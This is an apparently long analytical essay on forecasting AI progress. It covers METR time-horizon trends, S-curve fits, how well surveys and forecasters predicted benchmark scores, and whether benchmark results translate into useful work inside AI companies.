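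Something similar already happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated human completion times. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. The people who estimated the times seem to have underestimated how long the easiest problems in particular take, which made the weaker models look worse than they were and the trend look steeper.

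METR argues that such errors barely affect the long-run trend, because its longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest. That is roughly 13 doublings, so one extra doubling changes the average pace by about 8%. The evidence for acceleration since 2024 comes from far fewer doublings and from longer tasks. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has warned that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its guesses for long tasks are systematically wrong.

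### Steadier within one kind of work

On software tasks, human working time has been a much steadier scale than school grades. A single growth rate fits the time horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025, which range from seconds to hours. On exams, models passed several levels at once and then went years without passing another. The pace of growth in time horizons did change, but forecasters could measure the change in the same units.

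However, multiplying human working time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how AI difficulty changes with human time, without assuming the shape of the curve in advance. Difficulty rose with the logarithm of time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

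METR's revised estimates put GPT-4's horizon at under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at an hour in early 2025, so the leading models crossed the flat stretch in those two years. Crossing it may explain some of the fast growth from 2023. It can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the best models were already past it and horizons have continued to double much faster than every seven months.

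The scale also depends on whose time is measured. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict, but was worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a competent newcomer two hours, and someone who knows the project might finish them in a few minutes.

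Human working time does no better than grades at ordering tasks across different kinds of work. METR reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models process images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software tasks and about two minutes on making coffee in a real kitchen. If horizons for visual computer use also double every seven months, they are three to four years behind those for software. METR's main tasks also don't cover messy jobs or matters of judgement, where the lag may be different.

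### The S-curve hypothesis

An exponential trend can't continue forever, and an S-curve looks exponential in its early years. The two diverge near the S-curve's inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

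Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But they measured the error in raw time, where missing a two-second horizon by a factor of ten adds almost nothing and missing a three-hour horizon by 10% adds a lot, so the last few models mostly determine the result. They had also chosen their curve to minimise this error, while METR's line minimises the error in the logarithm. They acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable, and say that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rival one.

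An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, both released around June 2025, which would put the ceiling near three and a half hours. The later Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, although its interval included the ceiling. For Opus 4.6, on the revised tasks, even the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours. Horizons reached up to 27 hours by November, so the simple S-curve no longer fits.

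Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for the reasoning that developers began to train in 2024. Its inflection points are November 2024 and June 2026, so growth should have started to slow in the second half of 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown, but one that began only a few months ago would be hard to detect across a change of tasks. The idea behind the model is more likely to hold up than its dates. If each new method gives a burst of progress and then runs out, the line stays straight only while researchers keep finding new methods.

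*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped trends to METR's revised data and finds that they fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. The trend could also bend upwards, because an AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. METR notes that in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing the assumption about how sharply growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

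### Long projects made of short tasks

A hundred-question arithmetic test might take a child fifty minutes, but it is a thirty-second problem repeated a hundred times. METR tries to keep such cases out of its tasks, and counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task. Cotra suspects that most very long software projects are more like the arithmetic test than they seem.

Cotra's argument starts from how people divide work. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day spent writing a simple game is a little easier to divide, though the parts keep interfering with one another. A month-long project often goes better when a team splits it up, and teams nearly always split projects that take years. Few tasks seem to need a year of unbroken thought. Cotra gives one possible exception, a mathematician who struggles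 with a hard conjecture for a year before the breakthrough.

Cotra suggests that AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing the work and others carrying it out. If so, a forecaster should not wait for a one-year horizon before expecting AI to do one-year projects. Going from a 27-hour horizon to 80 hours takes less than two doublings, or about six months at the November pace. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes more than six, or nearly two years. These figures use the 50% horizon, though, and doing tasks consistently requires a higher success rate. Failures compound over the many parts of a project unless the agents notice them and try again.

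Cotra herself thinks that dividing a long project completely into separate assignments probably won't work. People on such a project rely on a sense of the whole that no list of assignments captures, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that sense might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than human teams do. By March 2026, they had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications. Those jobs would take a person weeks or months, while METR's time-horizon estimate for the best model was 12 hours.

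One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of one person's working time. If a programming project takes one person a year but twenty people only three weeks, it would count as a three-week task. A conjecture that takes one person a year to prove would still count as a one-year task if the work can't be divided among a team.

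## How well have forecasters dated exam results in advance?

To test whether exam results are predictable, we need forecasts recorded before the results came in. Researchers have collected many since 2016 through surveys, prize contests and expert panels, and enough of the forecast dates have now passed to compare the forecasts with the results.

Forecasters usually give a median, which they think the result is equally likely to land above or below, and a range around it. One bad median proves little, but if forecasters are well calibrated, about half of all results should land above their medians and about one in ten outside their 90% ranges.

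### A contest on MATH and MMLU

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best AI score on each of four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of robustness, which measures how often a system still labels a picture correctly after someone has altered it to cause a mistake.

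| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast. Only robustness improved more slowly than they expected. If their 90% ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside them would have been only about 5%.

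The size of the MATH error depended on when one paper came out. According to Planned Obsolescence, that paper raised the record from about 7% to 50% on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. If it had come out two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecast for June 2023 was 21%, which would have been far too low either way.

The contest may also have given people little reason to try hard, since prizes averaged about $20 per question. Its software also limited how wide some ranges could be. Neither problem applied to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which Steinhardt paid separately to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a 25% chance that AI would by then have passed the score it actually reached in 2022.

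Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the contestants did. A year later he made his own forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

Other forecasters still underestimated progress. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity included 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records on earlier, mostly geopolitical, questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts of results on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and of when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

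### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about future milestones since 2016. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 forecasts, from 352 researchers on 32 milestones, and judged them "just right" overall. But errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Planned Obsolescence notes that AI progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python around 2026, but it could in 2021.

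The next survey was in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay, or to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do such things within months.

Answers about more distant milestones also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same about every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. But *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that, as in the earlier surveys, researchers gave much later dates for occupations. Sarma and colleagues put the 2023 medians at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. They read the second question as also requiring businesses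 to adopt the technology, which might explain part of the 69-year gap but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The answers also change over time. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the median for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median year also depends partly on how the answers are analysed. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then fits a curve to each researcher's three pairs and combines the curves. If a researcher gives a 30% chance by 2070 and says nothing about later years, the choice of curve determines when that researcher's probability reaches 50%.

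The largest recorded miss concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven published in 2000. The median answer was about 2054, according to a scorecard of recent forecasts in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, although formal validation could take several years. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list.

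### A survey that got 2025 mostly right

Some forecasts were accurate. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the best end-of-year scores on five benchmarks. Epoch AI analysed the answers from just over 400 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected advanced AI soon.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
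|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The forecasters had the advantage of looking only a year ahead. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* indicates that 275 of 413 people answered after the announcement. They knew that the FrontierMath score had just risen from 2% to 24%, so a forecast of 40% took less foresight than the first column suggests.

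Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. Some reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending its trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny. A forecaster who predicts published scores has to consider both whether AI can achieve a score and whether it will be made public.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly every month since June 2025. It tests informed opinion better than a survey of a website's readers does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies.

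In its first survey, LEAP asked experts and members of the public to predict the best score on the original three tiers of FrontierMath, then 19%. The median expert predicted 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. A quarter of the experts predicted 60% or less, while 23% of them predicted at least 90%. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most, predicting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. According to his scorecard, the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

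The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on its hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. There were only 15 of these hardest problems, so one more or one fewer right answer would have changed the score by almost seven points. But Todd's scorecard gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, when he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

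In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasters had expected reaching that level to take about eight months.

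### A forecast revised after seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the 50% time horizon shows how hard it can be to tell whether a forecast has failed. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra went higher because recent progress might have been faster than the trend.

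By 5 March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra decided that the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the January forecast and far below her March guess.

However, METR had switched to new, harder tasks by November, and Cotra had been predicting performance on tasks like the old ones. The same models might have had a much longer horizon on the old tasks. Cotra had warned in March that METR might struggle to create tasks that could measure the true horizon by the end of the year. The January forecast may have been accurate, or it may only have looked accurate because the tasks changed.

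### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, by contrast, had mostly been slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected what they predicted within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. This rule is based on short-range predictions, so we can't use it to estimate how late their forecasts for the 2030s will be.

Some of AI leaders' boldest predictions failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions. Three of the misses were predictions for 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce, and that AI would be smarter than any human. The website has no named author and chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate leaders' forecasts are in general. Optimists were sometimes right.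 In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress on open mathematical problems, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made many more specific predictions. It described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, an event predicted for 24 months after publication would come eight months late.

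The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Its accuracy on time horizons depends on which curve is treated as the forecast. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the scenario's original published curve, which contained an error.

### Errors of months and errors of years

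The table expresses the clearest cases as errors in time. ForecastBench, in the sixth row, tests how well AI systems predict future events.

| Who forecast | When | What | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Writing simple Python programs | About 2026 | 2021 |
| Steinhardt's contest | 2021 | 52% on MATH | June 2025 | June 2022 (50%) |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Solving a major open maths problem | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
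| LEAP experts | Mid-2025 | 75% on FrontierMath | End of 2030 | By September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Late 2025 | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | End of 2030 | Around the end of 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | October 2025 | AI matching superforecasters on ForecastBench | Late 2026 | Probably by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Not by the end of 2025 |

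Most of the forecasts that were too slow missed by years, while *AI 2027* missed by months. But this comparison is unfair to the slow forecasters. If someone predicts in 2025 that a score will take until 2030, we can find out as early as 2026 that the prediction was too slow, but we can't find out that it was too fast until 2030. Forecasts that were too slow therefore make up a larger share of the long-range forecasts we can judge now than they will once all the predicted dates have passed.

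Forecasts of a score on a fixed date avoid this problem, because the result can be higher or lower than forecast. Steinhardt's contest for 2022 and the AI Digest survey for 2025 included nine such forecasts. Seven results were higher than forecast and two were lower. If each result were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least seven would be higher only about 9% of the time. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so these nine results are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be. The overall direction is still the same as in LEAP and the 2022 tournament.

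*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 settled questions from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. It found no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Some of the overestimated measures had little to do with AI progress. One question about computing power, for example, covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. In the 2022 tournament, the same people who underestimated AI scores were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so their error was not a general reluctance to predict technological change.

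### Three causes of the errors

Todd attributes many of his early errors to the trend break of 2024. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable way to limit the size of the error, but the forecast will be wrong if progress follows either trend. A forecaster who gives probabilities for a range of values can put high probabilities near both trends.

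LEAP's median expert predicted that the 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. This matches the old trend of doubling every seven months, starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. Todd predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

A forecaster can also react too strongly to one new result. Cotra's January forecast was only a little above the old trend, and the March revision followed a single, very uncertain estimate. If the November figure is comparable, the January forecast was more accurate than the March revision.

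Todd also says he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows, so forecasters who expect equal gains in points will predict too little progress on a benchmark that AI has just begun to solve and too much on one it has nearly solved.

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast after o3 implied a gain of 16 points on both FrontierMath (from 24% to 40%) and SWE-bench Verified (from 72% to 88%). Measured by the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, the SWE-bench gain is about 40% larger than the FrontierMath gain. FrontierMath scores rose as forecast, but SWE-bench scores fell seven points short of the forecast. At 72%, SWE-bench was already past the steepest point of the S-curve, though some forecasters had argued that it was on the steep part.

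That may not be the full explanation. Epoch AI found the result slightly puzzling, because models had between them solved 87% of the problems, and it thought the shortfall might be due to chance.

Some people have treated harder exams as far off. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Todd expected a larger gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The median LEAP expert put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040.

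A 10% forecast isn't necessarily wrong when the event happens, since one in ten events given that probability should happen. The survey median of 2054 is harder to defend, because it implied even odds of waiting almost 30 years or more. The forecasters were right that research problems are harder than exam questions, but a problem's difficulty for people doesn't translate into a fixed number of years for AI.

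Forecasters may also have underestimated what developers would spend. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Someone who expected spending to stay low would have had good reason to expect slow progress on hard exams too.

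### Would a trend line have done better?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters in the 2022 tournament with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. On the 38 settled questions, individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI, and many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple rules. The result therefore doesn't show that the trend rule would have beaten forecasters on the AI questions alone.

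FrontierMath allows a direct test. When Todd made his forecast in August 2025, he could have known two scores: 2% in December 2024 (before o3) and 19% in August. The table shows two ways of extending a straight line through them.

| | End of 2025 | September 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in percentage points | 28% | 47% | 53% |
| Line in log odds | 44% | 93% | 97% |
| Todd's forecast | – | – | 32% |
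| Best score | 40% | 94% | – |

The log-odds line fits both later results closely. The cruder line also beats Todd's forecast for 2026, and it would reach 75% in late 2027, three years before the median LEAP expert expected. But it is easy to choose a good line once the results are known, and a forecaster who extends a trend must first decide which results belong to it. The AI Digest survey had recorded 24% for o3 in December 2024. A forecaster who started from that figure instead of 2% would have seen the score fall to 19% by August, and might have concluded that progress had stopped.

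A trend line would also have failed in 2021. The best published score on MATH had been about 7% since January, so the line would have been flat. The contestants' forecast of 12.7% was a little better. Simple extrapolation works best with several comparable results and at least one rise, which a new exam lacks.

It did better on ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. In October 2025, the best AI model in the sample scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would close the gap in a little over a year. The Institute's straight-line projection had them matching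 superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The date predicted by the line was only a few months too late. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions settled so far favour AI, because most concern the near future and topics with plenty of data. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it selects and promotes superforecasters, but the objection is reasonable. It makes the result weaker evidence about AI's judgement in general, but doesn't affect how well the line predicted the benchmark.

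Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) attributes the best records in capability forecasting largely to people who trusted straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. One example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and later work as agents, mostly held up, but its political and cultural predictions mostly did not. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on, which would make the same forecasters less reliable.

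### Accurate scores, different dates for advanced AI

Forecasters who predict exam scores well don't agree about when transformative AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risks by 2100, including the risk from AI.

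Two people can expect the same scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that advanced AI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards AI that can do all human work, so even perfect predictions of the scores would not settle their disagreement.

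## Does a high exam score predict useful work?

People who predict when AI will pass a doctoral exam usually want to know when it will do a scientist's work, so they assume that an AI that can pass the exam can do the job. Kwa and colleagues questioned this assumption at the start of their 2025 paper on time horizons, writing that despite rapid progress on benchmarks, the real-world meaning of the scores "remains unclear".

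### Why the step is safer for people

An exam lasts a few hours and samples a small part of what a job demands. A bar exam tests whether candidates know the law and can apply it to a problem that someone else has written out. It doesn't test whether they would notice that a client has left out an important fact, remember what a colleague said last week, or ask for help with a case they can't handle alone. Examiners can omit these skills because nearly every candidate has them to some degree. Professions also have other ways to catch people who lack them, such as the years medical graduates spend working under supervision before they practise alone.

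An AI model may lack any of these skills, for the same reasons that its abilities are jagged. Suppose a job requires the skill tested by an exam and five others, all independent of each other. If 99% of the people who pass have each of the other five, about 95% can do the job. If an AI that passes has only a 70% chance of having each one, it has about a 17% chance of being able to do the job. The exam may have measured the tested skill equally well in both cases.

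Preparation can also make an exam score a worse predictor. A student who studies only past papers may pass without being much use at work, and developers can train a model on far more exam-like problems than any student could read.

An exam score can also underestimate how useful an AI system is. A system that reads ten thousand documents overnight could be valuable to a law firm even if it failed the bar exam. So we need evidence from actual work, or from tasks that resemble it more closely than exams do.

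### Messy tasks and matters of judgement

METR's tasks are closer to work than exam questions are, but Kwa and colleagues listed five ways they are still easier than real jobs. A computer scores every task, which rules out most open-ended ones. No other agents are involved, so the model never has to coordinate or compete. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. The task environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

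Kwa and colleagues turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score every task that takes a person at least a minute. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been Kwa and colleagues' main result, since the messier tasks are more like real work.

The 30% figure describes models from early 2025 and earlier, so it is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Even the messier tasks were tidier than most jobs, because a computer could still score them. Some tasks may also have been familiar to the models. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of longer tasks in METR's set and found that eleven of those had published solutions, whereas an employer's problems usually have none. A reader who defended the graph replied that critics should predict how far the trend will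 fail to carry over to other work. The reader also said that METR's tests of other kinds of task had probably refuted the critics who expected exponential growth only in software.

In November 2026, METR reported on tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful to the staff. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero all year, even though the designs were improving.

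A model can do well on well-defined tasks and still show poor judgement. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. One open-ended task is not enough to measure the size of this weakness.

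### Work inside the AI companies

AI companies can observe how well models do tasks that their employees need done. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the rates would be too high if agents failed more often on those.

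A second OpenAI report, in November, estimated how often agents succeeded without any help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of one kind of task and 20% of another. If researchers move from an even split to delegating the easier kind 90% of the time, the overall success rate rises from 40% to 56% with no change in the agents. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would lower the rate. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work as the year went on.

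Success also varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). A computer can test much of that code, so the difficulty of checking results can't be the only reason AI does worse at work than on benchmarks.

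The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra a few months later. In the September report, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. This could mean agents plan badly, or researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

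Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speedup. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

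A controlled experiment can measure usefulness more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one task, and the result could be scored by timing the program. Repeating it with open-ended tasks and later models could show whether gains on benchmarks continue to make people more productive.

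### Naam's comparison with projected horizons

The largest published estimate of the gap comes from technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam compared forecasters' projected time horizons with horizons based on internal data from OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. One set of projections converts a model's ECI score into a METR time horizon.

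| Projection | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, for the same models the companies used | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027*, original scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI conversion, for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Agents with a 12-minute horizon can still complete nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, because the horizon uses a demanding standard of 80% success, and success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

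OpenAI's success rates for October provide a rough check. If we treat the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale), METR's curve fitted through the two results crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes. The 80% figure is fragile because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, it would have been 24 minutes.

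The projected horizon of 26.7 hours is harder to defend. It is almost the same as the longest horizon that METR reported in November, but METR's figure is for 50% success, not 80%. METR's 80% horizons have been four to ten times shorter than its 50% horizons, which would make the best measured 80% horizon about three to seven hours. That is roughly 14 to 34 times OpenAI's internal horizon, not 133 times. The ratio of 133 comes from converting index scores into horizons, which assumes that an extra point on the index still lengthens the horizon as much as it used to.

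Even a 33-fold gap may not be entirely a difference in ability, because the comparison makes several other assumptions:

- **People would take equally long on both sets of tasks.** METR timed outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, adjusting for this could reduce the gap to between two and seven times.
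- **The internal tasks are possible.** If 15% of them fail for reasons no agent could overcome, such as a missing file, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, a 94% horizon is four times shorter than an 80% horizon if the slope β is 1, and ten times shorter if it is 0.6.
- **Length is a good guide to difficulty.** Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If this is also true of the companies' tasks, a slight improvement could move OpenAI's horizon from 12 minutes to 30, and cut a 33-fold gap to 13-fold.

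These effects may overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied together. The errors that ErnestScribbler estimated in METR's human times are too small to close a 33-fold gap.

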